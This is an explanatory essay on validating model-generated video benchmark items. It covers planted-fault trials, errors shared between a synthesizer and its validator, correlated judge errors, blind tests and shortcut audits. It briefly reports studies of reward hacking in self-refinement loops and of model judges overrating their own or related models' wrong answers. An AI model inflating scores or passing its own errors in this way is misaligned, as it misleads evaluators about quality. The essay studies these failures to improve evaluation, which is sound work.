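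Models can fail to correct an early mistake about a video even when they can look again. *Open-OmniCoach* tested three versions of a 30-billion-parameter open model on 1,000 questions with human-annotated facts. In runs where an early observation contradicted one of those facts, the model corrected it after further viewing only 9% to 13% of the time. These models were reviewing their own observations, so a separate validator may do better, but access to the footage may not be enough for it to catch errors.

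The same project relies on earlier findings that models verify specific facts more reliably than they describe complex scenes from scratch. Its pipeline therefore has a model draft a description of each segment and then compare the draft with the footage. A validator for benchmark items could similarly break each item into narrow questions, such as "Is the blue cup on the desk at 14:50?", which are easier to check than whether the whole item is correct.

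### A trial with planted faults

These results come from different models and materials, so none of them shows how well a particular validator will work on a particular set of videos. A builder can find that out with a small trial, by taking items that people have confirmed against the footage, making copies with one known fault each, and sending both versions to the validator.

The faults should include the ones that the pipeline is likely to produce. The reviewers' rejection criteria in *VGenST-Bench* are a useful starting point, since they cover wrong keys, multiple correct options and questions that a model can answer without the video. Experts auditing *VIRA-Bench* also removed items because the clip did not show enough to answer them. The corrected coffee-cup question, "Where did I leave the coffee I made?", can be altered in several of these ways:

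| Fault | Change to the item | What the validator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated key | Record "on the kitchen counter" as the key | Check later footage |
| Wrong object | Record "on the draining rack", where the white cup is | Tell the two cups apart |
| Two correct answers | Replace a distractor with "beside the keyboard" | Compare every option with the footage |
| Missing evidence | Ask how much coffee was left, though the camera never shows inside the cup | Notice that the video doesn't answer the question |
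| Guessable answer | Change the distractors to the roof, the oven and the fish tank | Judge the options without the video |

Each faulty copy also needs believable evidence. If the key says "on the kitchen counter" but the attached frame shows a desk, the validator can reject the item without checking the rest of the video. For an outdated key, the right evidence is the real frame from 5:20 and a justification written by the synthesizer.

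The validator should have the same prompt, tools and frame limit as in the real pipeline, and nothing in its input should reveal that the trial contains planted faults. Each review should be a new call, so that the same item can appear in both its sound and faulty versions. With 100 faulty copies per type of fault, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With 300 sound items, a false rejection rate of 10% has a margin of about three points.

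The catch rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a validator that rejects half of all items at random will catch half of the faults. Recording whether the criticism identifies the planted fault also helps, because a rejection for the wrong reason leads the synthesizer to change the wrong thing. A second run with the video tools turned off is useful too. If the validator catches just as many outdated keys without the footage, it is reacting to the wording.

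To predict the quality of accepted items, let *w* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. After one review, with no revisions, the faulty share of the accepted items is

*w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

If 20% of drafts are faulty and the validator wrongly rejects 10% of sound items, catching 50% of the faulty drafts leaves 12% of the accepted items faulty, while catching 80% leaves 5%. Running the full loop on the planted items will then show how many faults the revisions repair and how many get past a later review uncorrected.

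The overall catch rate has to reflect how common each fault is in real drafts. Suppose a validator catches 80% of items with two correct answers but only 20% of outdated keys. A trial with equal numbers of each would give 50%. If outdated keys make up three-quarters of the real faults and items with two correct answers make up the rest, the catch rate on real drafts is 35%. People can estimate these proportions by checking a few hundred first drafts.

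Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. A person who edits a key creates a mistake that is visible in the footage, whereas a synthesizer often makes mistakes because something is hard to see. The validator may have the same difficulty. The trial should therefore include real faults that people found in the pilot drafts, with a separate catch rate for them. If that rate is much lower than the rate for planted faults, the builder should use it to decide how many accepted items people need to check.

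## How errors survive the feedback loop

A trial with planted faults measures how many wrong answer keys a validator catches. Two validators with equal catch rates can still differ in usefulness, because it matters which faults they miss. Some wrong keys are slips, where the synthesizer used the wrong minute of the video or mixed up two options. Others are shared errors, where the validator makes the same mistake as the synthesizer. Another review removes most of the remaining slips but few of the shared errors.

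### False statements in the text both models read

In *EgoEverything*, the synthesizer and the validator start from the same action summary. Suppose the summary in the coffee-cup example had a false line placing the blue cup back in the kitchen at 15:00. The synthesizer would record "on the draining rack" as the correct answer. The validator would read the same line, open the frame from 15:10, find a cup on the rack and accept the item. But the cup in that frame is the white one, and the blue one is still on the desk.

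A validator with access to the footage may still trust a false line in the text summary. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports that VLMs given an image and a conflicting text usually followed the text more than half the time, even when the text was wrong. Open models did so more than proprietary ones, and Claude Sonnet was the most resistant. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a test with deliberately wrong captions, where most failures came from models accepting the caption as true. Sometimes a model reached the right answer by ignoring the caption, without mentioning the conflict. A validator that does the same may reject one item but leave the false line in the summary, where it can spoil other questions about the same stretch of video.

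A VLM's preference for text can vary with the strength of the evidence. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) treats a VLM as combining its prior beliefs with evidence from text and image, each weighted by its own bias. A VLM can then give extra weight to the image and still follow the text, because the text is the stronger evidence. Say a blurred frame favours the desk over the rack by 2 to 1, while the summary favours the rack by 10 to 1. Even if the VLM counts the frame twice, making it 4 to 1 for the desk, the evidence still favours the rack. On this account, a false summary does the most damage where the footage is dark, distant or brief, which is also where a model writing the summary is most likely to make mistakes.

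Tang and colleagues had people correct the summaries first, which addresses the source of the problem. A builder who lacks the resources for that could give the validator a reduced summary that lists times and rooms but no objects. The validator could still use it to locate the right part of the recording, but would have to get the cup's position from the footage.

### Objects that both models misread

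Tang and colleagues report that the most common failure in the *EgoEverything* loop is misidentifying objects that are far away, partly hidden, badly lit or distorted by the angle of view. The validator checks the same frames, so it faces the same conditions. The wording of the question can also mislead it. If a coffee grinder has been mistaken for a pepper mill, the question "Where did I leave the pepper mill?" leads the validator to expect a pepper mill there. Even if the recorded location is right, a tested model that correctly recognises the grinder may be marked wrong because it finds no pepper mill.

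Models also share errors because they receive the same frames. Suppose two models from different companies each get one frame every ten seconds, starting at the same moment. Each will miss half of all five-second events, and both will miss the same ones. If the second model's frames start five seconds later, at least one of the models will get a frame of every such event. This shift requires no extra frames, and in this example it prevents more shared errors than using models from different companies.

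Other weaknesses are in the models themselves, and changing the frames does not remove them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) documents cases in which three separately trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer about a still image, ignoring the part the researchers had altered. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this more systematically, using questions about medical images. Six models answered the questions, and each then judged every wrong answer that any of the six had given. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of the others, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model is as a judge and how easily each model's errors pass in general. A second copy of the synthesizer is therefore likely to be a poor choice of validator.

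Some errors may survive because of how the loop presents the draft. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) summarises text experiments by Tsui (2025) on 14 open models. The models corrected errors attributed to someone else but often missed identical errors in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. A separate validator call that presents the draft as another author's work should reduce this effect. It won't solve the whole problem, because the judges in the medical test received every answer under the same prompt and still favoured their own mistakes.

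### Revisions that persuade without correcting

If the validator flags the evidence for "on the kitchen counter" as insufficient, the synthesizer can add three more frames from between 5:20 and 6:00. These frames are genuine, but they all show the cup beside the kettle before the wearer carries it to the desk. The item now looks better supported, although its answer key is still wrong.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured an early version of this effect in text. They had six language models translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, criticise their own translations and revise them for up to ten rounds. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. The pipeline kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The researchers define a model's self-bias as the average amount by which its score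 for its own work exceeds the true score.

A human rater scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after ten rounds of revision. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 19.6 to 21.9. The human scores showed no measurable improvement in any model's translations, although an automatic measure showed gains in fluency and understandability.

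One of GPT-4's translations shows how a mistake can survive revision. The sentence should have described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 wrote of "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Both the human and GPT-4 scored this −11. Two revisions later, the opening and the verb for speaking had changed, but the translation still said that the animals had developed diabetes. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4 now scored its translation 0.

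Keeping whichever revision scores highest contributes to the drift, because if a model's scores contain errors, this rule favours versions that the model overrates. The team found the same effect without any revision, by having a model write several translations and choose the one it scored highest. For the small open model LLaMA2-7B, self-bias rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. A loop that resubmits items until the validator accepts them selects in a similar way, and the items that pass will include some that pass because of the validator's weak points.

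Xu, Zhu and colleagues used one model in every role, which left open whether models also favour output from related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested this by having models check each other's solutions to problems, using 12 models from four families. Verifiers were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from their own family. Even across families, a verifier accepted more wrong solutions from models whose outputs resembled its own.

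Scores can also be inflated when the judge shares a conversation history with the editor. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) compares two model judges scoring essays that a model repeatedly edited. The judge inside the editing loop scored the edited essays well above human ratings, while the judge outside it stayed close to them. Whether the editor and judge saw the same history mattered more than how long that history was. The last review in a benchmark pipeline should therefore be a fresh call that receives the finished item without the earlier objections and replies.

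Some judge models accept answers that contain no solution, even without a long exchange. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, describes tests in which the answer was only a symbol or a stock phrase used to open a worked solution. These answers raised the average false acceptance rate to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 15% for GPT-4o.

Accurate criticism from outside gave a much better result in the translation study. A scoring program compared each draft with a correct translation and gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of its errors, but no corrections. With this feedback, GPT-4 improved the human score for the sentence about the mice from −11 to −1 in two revisions. A validator of video questions has no correct answer to work from, only its own reading of the footage.

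### Where self-correction helps

Later studies of self-correction report better results, at least for some tasks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that having models criticise and revise their own answers raised average accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 80.0% to 81.1% on common-sense questions.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) links the gain from self-correction to how easily a model can check an answer. The clearest case is a logic puzzle in which a model must set variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and a second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average. It turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the puzzles. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, that figure reached 13.25%, for Claude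 Haiku 4.5 on one set of multiple-choice questions. The model corrected 12.75% of its answers on that set, so its accuracy fell slightly.

A model can check from the text whether two answer options overlap or the question mentions a timestamp, so a revision loop should handle those faults well. The model can also easily check whether a cup is on a desk at 16:40 in the video, if a clear frame exists and the model opens it. But if the cup is a few pixels wide, a second pass may change a correct answer key as readily as a wrong one.

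Criticism from a separate model carries the same risk. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tested judges whose written criticism went back to the model that had produced the answer, and none gave an overall benefit. Some criticism didn't help the model find its error. Some focused on minor style issues in fully correct answers, and the revisions occasionally made those answers wrong. Prompting a validator for at least one criticism of every item encourages this kind of needless revision. Telling it to leave the answer key unchanged unless it can name a video frame that contradicts the key would protect sound items better.

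It is less clear whether a stronger synthesizer makes the loop more or less useful. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek on a set of mathematics problems, where they had 66% and 94% accuracy. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek corrected only 16.7%. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper mistakes. However, DeepSeek made only about 30 errors in 500 problems, so it corrected only five, and the difference could be due to chance. Li's explanation is still plausible for video, because if a synthesizer rarely picks the wrong minute, its remaining errors will mostly be hard perceptual ones.

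### What a second check adds

The formula for the planted-fault trial gives the share of wrong keys after one check, but repeated checks are easier to follow using the ratio of wrong to sound items. A check with catch rate *c* and false rejection rate *f* passes a share 1 − *c* of the wrong items and 1 − *f* of the sound ones, so it multiplies the ratio by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*). If 20% of drafts are wrong, the ratio starts at 1 to 4, or 0.25. A check that catches 50% of wrong keys and rejects 10% of sound items multiplies it by 0.5/0.9. The ratio falls to 0.139, so 12.2% of the accepted items are wrong. A second check with the same rates would lower that share to 7.2%, but only if it also catches 50% of the wrong keys that the first check missed.

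Now suppose that half of the wrong keys are slips, which each check catches 90% of the time, and half are shared errors, which each check catches 10% of the time. The average catch rate on first drafts is still 50%. For 1,000 drafts, with rejected items discarded, the counts are:

| | Drafts | After one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 800 | 720 | 648 |
| Slips | 100 | 10 | 1 |
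| Shared errors | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Share with a wrong key | 20% | 12.2% | 11.2% |

The first check does as well as before. The second catches only 18 of the 100 wrong keys that reach it, because 90 of those 100 are shared errors. It also discards 72 sound items, four for every wrong key it catches. Further checks can't push the share of wrong keys below 11.1%, because each removes a tenth of both the shared errors and the sound items, so their ratio stays the same.

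More checks can make the benchmark worse. If each check catches 5% of shared errors and 95% of slips, the first check again leaves 12.2% of the remaining items wrong. That share rises to 12.3% after the second check and 12.8% after the third, because the validator rejects sound items at a higher rate than items with shared errors.

In the case shown in the table, the first check rejects 18% of the drafts and the second rejects 11% of what remains. One in nine items still has a wrong key, but a builder who watches only the rejection rate could easily conclude from the drop that the items are nearly clean.

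Sending rejected items back for revision mostly affects how many items are accepted. Suppose the synthesizer repairs 80% of the slips returned after the first check, repairs none of the shared errors, and leaves the correct items correct. After a second review of the returned items, the loop has accepted about 968 items instead of 820, and 11.5% of the accepted items are wrong. The extra 148 items help the builder's budget, but the answer keys are hardly more reliable.

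Dividing faults into two types is a simplification, since real faults range from obvious to nearly invisible. But whenever some faults are harder to catch than others, checks remove the easy ones first, so later checks catch a smaller share of what remains. Multiplying two validators' miss rates therefore underestimates how many faults pass both. In this example, each validator misses 50% of the wrong keys, so multiplying gives 25%, but 41% pass both checks.

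### How often models make the same mistake

The best evidence on shared errors comes from text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

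A validator that answers the question before seeing the key can still confirm a wrong key if it makes the same mistake as the synthesizer. Suppose it errs 40% of the time on five-option items with a wrong key. If it picked among the four wrong options at random, it would confirm 10% of the wrong keys. If it chose the synthesizer's answer in 60% of its errors, it would confirm 24%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had published a direct link between the models. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence that a validator will make different mistakes.

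Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If each answers 80% of five-option questions correctly, both would choose the right option 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and the same wrong option 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × ¼), so the expected agreement is 65%. If the two models being compared agree on 79% of the questions, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. Zero would mean they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every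 option, but this version uses only their chosen answers. A builder can calculate it for candidate pairs of synthesizer and validator on a few hundred items with trusted answer keys.

Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Even after adjusting for accuracy, they found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

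Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on how much extra judges are worth. Suppose *n* judges have equally variable errors, and the errors of any two have an average correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent judges. The group therefore carries as much information, in this sense, as a smaller number of independent judges:

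effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In one test, each judge saw two responses to a prompt and had to choose the one that the dataset recorded as better. Ten open judges, made from five models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three chose wrongly on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

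As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.56, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 1.8 independent judges. The errors of the two checks in the table above have a correlation of 0.39 across all 1,000 drafts, counting false rejections, so the example falls between the two groups that Hossain and colleagues tested.

The formula doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, and an average correlation can hide a small group of judges that fail together. The general result is still well supported. In the tests that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, nine frontier judges amounted to about two effective votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though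 for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Even checking with a different type of model may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for fixed answers and writes no text. In the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. Some of these "errors" may reflect human rating conventions that the written criteria didn't state, but that wouldn't make the models any more useful as checks on each other.

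### Choosing a second model for video

Almost all of these measurements are of text judgments, many of them about which response people prefer. They show that changing the company, prompt or model type doesn't guarantee different mistakes, but they don't provide a correlation that a benchmark builder can use in calculations for video. Two video models may share more errors than text judges because both receive the same sparse frames, or fewer because they can look at different parts of the recording.

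Results with still images are similar to the text results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combines the answers of 17 VLMs on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. A weighted vote scored 86.7%, barely above the best single model's 86.3%, although at least one model was right on 95.1% of the questions. On one group of questions, 2.5% of the total, the best model scored 79% and the vote scored 0%. Five of the 17 models came from a single family, and models from that family helped to outvote the best model by giving the same wrong answers.

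Mixing strong and weak models can add independent evidence, but this helps only if the added judges are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open judges. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On that dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a group of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, the mixed group scored 71.3% and the smaller group 68.0%.

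A weaker model may be more useful for choosing which benchmark items people check than for voting on them, because its many mistakes then add review time but don't remove good questions.

The first validator is still useful. In the worked example it removed 90 of 100 slips and lowered the share of wrong keys from 20% to 12.2%. The critic in *LiveClin*, which compared medical questions with their source reports, also produced a clear improvement. A second or third model is harder to justify unless it sees different frames, works without the summary, or has been shown to catch real faults that the first one misses.

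### Good questions with wrong answers

An audit from November 2026 shows how much a question and its answer can differ in quality. In *Teaching What to Look For*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 43,477 questions about 5,979 videos to train a captioning model to look at the right moments. A typical question asks which object a person is using between two and four seconds. Gemini also wrote an answer to each question and a short statement of the visual evidence.

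An automatic validator checked every question. It rejected invalid time ranges, duplicates, missing answers or evidence, and questions that gave away the answer or assumed an event. Gemini rewrote the rejected ones until all 43,477 passed. Two experts then compared 344 questions from 50 randomly chosen videos with the footage:

| What the experts checked | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about something visible in the video | 343 of 344 | 99.7% |
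| The time range covers the evidence | 342 of 344 | 99.4% |
| The answer agrees with the video | 310 of 344 | 90.1% |

The 34 wrong answers did no harm in this project because the training used only the questions. In a benchmark, they would have been errors in the answer key. Each wrong answer came with a statement of evidence, because the validator rejected any question without one, but nothing in the pipeline checked that statement against the video.

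The validator checked the form of each item, as it was designed to do. A builder could truthfully report that every item had passed validation and that 99.7% of the questions were grounded, without revealing that one answer in ten was wrong. With 344 questions, the margin of error on that rate is about three percentage points, and probably somewhat more because the questions come from only 50 videos.

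These questions were also relatively easy to answer, because each one specified which seconds of the video to look at. In *EgoEverything*, the synthesizer has to find the evidence in a long recording and determine whether the answer still holds at the question time, so its first drafts may well contain more wrong answer keys.

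## Screening by rules, blind tests and model failures

Most benchmark builders run automatic screens on the items that pass the feedback loop. Simple rules catch wording and format errors. Blind tests find items that a model can answer from the text alone. Failure screens keep only the items that models get wrong even with the video. Rules and blind tests are useful and easy to run, but neither can confirm that the answer key is correct. Failure screens make a benchmark harder, but they also raise the share of wrong keys, sometimes by a lot.

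### Rules that need no model

A program can check thousands of items in seconds, so it makes sense to run the rules first and again after anyone rewords an item. The most basic rules cover format and require each item to have the right number of options, no duplicate options and exactly one key. Wang and colleagues ran checks of this kind on the 2,400 drafts for *VIRA-Bench* and also dropped near-duplicate questions about the same clip. Together these rules removed 5.8% of the drafts.

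Near-duplicate questions are common in published benchmarks. Song and colleagues' *Video-Index* audit found that they make up at least half of the items in 63 benchmarks. In TimeScope, for example, two questions ask what a girl does after she gets a cup of coffee, one about an hour-long video and the other about a three-minute one, with the same six options and the same correct answer. Such repetition makes a benchmark look larger than it is. By the audit's measure of variety, 200 items drawn from a typical benchmark are equivalent to about 32 completely different ones.

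A similarly worded question, such as "Where did I leave my cup?", can still be a good one for fifty different recordings if the answers vary. When Song and colleagues cleaned their own samples, they treated two items as duplicates only if the questions were nearly identical and the video, options and answer all matched. That rule removed 1.1% of the sampled items, and it would miss the TimeScope pair because the two videos differ. A builder can delete strict duplicates automatically and have a person look at groups of similar questions that share an answer.

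Another set of rules keeps the correct option from standing out. In *VIRA-Bench*, every option's length must be within 20% of the average for its item. An item from ExAct, a benchmark of expert comments on physical skills, would have failed this rule. Its five options are pieces of advice about shooting a basketball, and they average 24 words, so each would need at least about 19. The correct one has 16. It is also the only option that gives no reason for the advice, and the only one that says "participant" instead of "player". Claude Opus 5 picked it without seeing the question or the video, and did the same on 240 of the 300 ExAct items in the audit's sample.

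Wang and colleagues also require distractors to mention concrete events from the clip and to match the other options in tone and certainty. A program can't check these requirements as easily as length, but it can flag absolute words such as "always" and "never". Experienced test-takers avoid options with these words because a single exception would make the option false. A program can also shuffle the options so that the key appears equally often in each position. Shuffling takes one line of code, but on 16 of the 113 benchmarks in the audit, an attacker gained a measurable advantage just from knowing which positions had been correct most often.

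Other rules depend on what the benchmark is for. Tang and colleagues remove questions from *EgoEverything* if they are about walls, ceilings, floors or the wearer's own body, refer to a timestamp, or use the word "video". A plain word match would also reject "Where did I put the video game?", so a builder should read a sample of the questions each rule removes.

Some cues become apparent only when people read the questions. Attarde, Ali and colleagues found this with *K9-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 4,744 questions about videos of dogs. Many of their questions contained phrases such as "the man" or "speaker 1", which made the answers easier to find without following what the dog did. They had another language model, GLM-4.5-Flash, remove these phrases.

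None of these rules compares an item with the footage, so an item with an outdated key or a misidentified object can pass every check. A rule can detect two identical options but not two options that are both true, such as "on the desk" and "beside the keyboard".

### Running a blind test

In a blind test, a model must answer from the question and options alone, without the video. If it picks the key, the builder may remove the item as guessable. The test can catch cues that nobody thought to write a rule for. In one question from MMR-V, another benchmark in the audit, the model must choose a suitable title for a video. Ten of the eleven options are generic phrases about ratings, technology or work. Two models that had not seen the video picked the other option, which names an episode of the series *Black Mirror*.

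The instructions given to the model affect the result of a blind test. Song and colleagues tell the model that it will not see the video and should guess the most likely answer. Without that instruction, a cautious model may decline to answer, and the builder's program would count the refusal as a wrong answer and keep a question that can be guessed without the video.

The program that scores the answers can cause the same problem. Piercy and colleagues tested a model on Q-Bench-Video without showing it the videos. Chance is 37.3%, but the benchmark's own scoring program gave the model 17.3%. It accepted only a bare letter, and 562 of the 868 answers put the letter in brackets. A more tolerant program scored the same answers at 50.8%. A blind score far below chance therefore suggests a problem with the test rather than well-written questions. Song and colleagues flag any benchmark whose blind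 score is at least ten points below chance.

### What lucky guesses cost

A random guesser answers 20% of five-option questions correctly, so a filter that removes every question the guesser gets right deletes a fifth of the sound questions by chance. If the filter removes a question only when two independent random guessers are both right, it deletes 4% of the sound questions.

The stricter rule also lets through more items that can be guessed. Suppose an item is partly guessable, so that each model picks the key 60% of the time. The table compares four removal rules for five-option items, assuming the models guess independently.

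| The filter removes an item if | Unguessable items removed | Partly guessable items removed |
|---|---|---|
| One model is right | 20% | 60% |
| Either of two models is right | 36% | 84% |
| Both of two models are right | 4% | 36% |
| At least two of three models are right | 10.4% | 64.8% |

A two-out-of-three vote among models removes more of the partly guessable items than a single model does, and about half as many sound ones. In practice the advantage is smaller, because language models tend to make the same guesses.

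Asking one model several times, with the options reordered each time, helps less than adding a second model. Reordering cancels out luck that comes from an option's position, but a model biased toward a phrase such as "on the windowsill" will choose it in any order.

Blind filters removed a much larger share of questions from *K9-Bench* than from *VIRA-Bench*. For *VIRA-Bench*, Wang and colleagues had two models guess at four-option questions and removed the 10.6% that both got right. Random guessing alone would have removed 6.25%, so chance may account for more than half of the removals. For *K9-Bench*, Attarde and colleagues removed the five-option questions that a majority vote of three language models got right. These made up 42.58% of the questions, compared with about 10% expected from random guessing, so chance explains only a small part of the removals.

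The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a two-out-of-three vote removes more than a rule that requires both of two models. But the way the *K9-Bench* options were written may also have made the answers easier to guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each question and its correct answer from the video itself, then wrote the distractors from a text narration. Attarde and colleagues chose the narration partly to keep the distractors from becoming too specific, but this could leave the correct answer as the most detailed of the five options. *VIRA-Bench*'s rules on length, detail and tone were meant to prevent this.

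The order of the steps also affects how much review work lucky guesses waste. Tang and colleagues ran the *EgoEverything* blind filter after human review, so a person had already checked every item that the filter discarded because of a lucky guess. Running the filter before review takes one short text call per item and saves that work. The filter is worth repeating after review on items whose wording the reviewers changed.

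*EgoEverything* kept only the items that its filter model guessed wrong, so anyone who knew that model's guesses could rule out one option on every item, which would raise the chance level from 20% to 25%. The filter also makes surprising answers more common. Cups are usually on kitchen counters, for example, but removing predictable answers leaves more cups in unlikely places than an assistant would encounter in a real home.

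### Whether filtered benchmarks resist guessing

After filtering, Tang and colleagues gave three VLMs the text of the *EgoEverything* questions without the video. LongVA scored 21.8% and VideoLLaMA3-7B scored 22.9%, close to the 20% expected by chance, so the filter worked well against those two. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 35.9%. If it guessed at random on every item it could not answer from the text, it could answer about 20% of the items from the text and guessed the rest. Tang and colleagues conclude that their questions cannot be answered from text alone, but that claim is too strong given Gemini's score.

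The result for *K9-Bench* is worse. Song and colleagues sampled 299 of the 4,744 items that remained after its filter. One model they tested scored 65.5% without the video and 74.8% with 32 frames. In the original paper, the best score with video was 40.1%, by the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this difference may come from the test setup, because Qwen3-VL-8B scored 28.8% with 32 frames in the *K9-Bench* paper but 51% in the audit. Even so, a blind score so close to the score with video means that the filter left many guessable items.

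A blind filter removes only the questions that one model, or a few, could guess at the time. Later models can answer some of the rest because they have more world knowledge and pick up different patterns in the options. The 840 questions that Song and colleagues released with their audit are an extreme case. The pool had been screened by removing everything Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from text. Without the video, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.4% on the 840 questions, while Claude Opus 5 scored 21.3%. A builder who measures blind accuracy with the filter model will get a low number that is a poor estimate of any other model's blind accuracy.

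Piercy and colleagues tested six well-known benchmarks in November 2026. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and options, first without the video and then with it. They also wrote a simple program that picks an answer from features of the text without using a model.

| Benchmark | Chance | Simple program | Gemini without video | Gemini with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
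| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Q-Bench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% |

Without the video, Gemini kept about half of its accuracy on average, though part of that is chance. Counting only the points above chance, it kept 29% on average, from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. EgoSchema's figure was the highest even though its builders had in 2023 removed questions that a language model could answer from the text.

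These figures show how high a model can score without any ability to understand video. They do not mean that Gemini ignored the video on half of the questions, because a model that could have guessed an answer may still have found it in the footage. Piercy and colleagues also can't tell how much of the blind accuracy comes from general knowledge and how much from training on the questions.

The blind score is still one of the most useful numbers a builder can publish. It should come from a strong, recent model that took no part in writing or filtering the items. The simple program is also worth running, because it beat chance on all six benchmarks, by up to ten points, and builders can check any item it gets right for an obvious cue.

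### The audit of 115 benchmarks

In October 2026, Song and colleagues published the broadest test of shortcuts. They took up to 300 questions from each of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks and attacked them at five levels, each giving the attackers more to work with.

| Level | What the attackers can use | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|---|
| Option | The options alone, or the most common position of the key | 17 |
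| Text | The question and the options | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions in the benchmark and their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 separate frames | 27 |
| Order | Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |

A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best attacker comes within five percentage points of a reference model that sees the video properly, usually Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. Thirty-five benchmarks break before the attacker sees any frames, and 38 do not break at any of the five levels.

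A benchmark can count as broken without its questions being easy to guess. On HourVideo, where chance is 20%, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 scored between 21% and 25% with 32 frames. An attacker that does no better than chance is within five points of those scores, so the definition counts HourVideo as broken at the option level, but the problem is that the reference model can hardly answer the questions. Song and colleagues note that option-level breaks are concentrated on benchmarks like this. Most text-level breaks are on benchmarks where the reference model scores far above chance, so they are better evidence of guessable questions.

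The frame level matters when a model writes questions from captions or summaries, because such questions can often be answered from a text description alone. Of the 78 benchmarks with complete results at this level, a model that read only captions came within five points of the reference on 23, and a model that saw only a single frame did so on eight. Benchmark builders can run the caption test with the summaries that the question-writing model already uses.

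Of the 89 benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, 30 (34%) broke before any frame was seen, compared with five of the 26 (19%) released up to 2024. About the same share of each group broke at the option level. The increase came from the text and pool levels, where one older benchmark and 17 newer ones broke.

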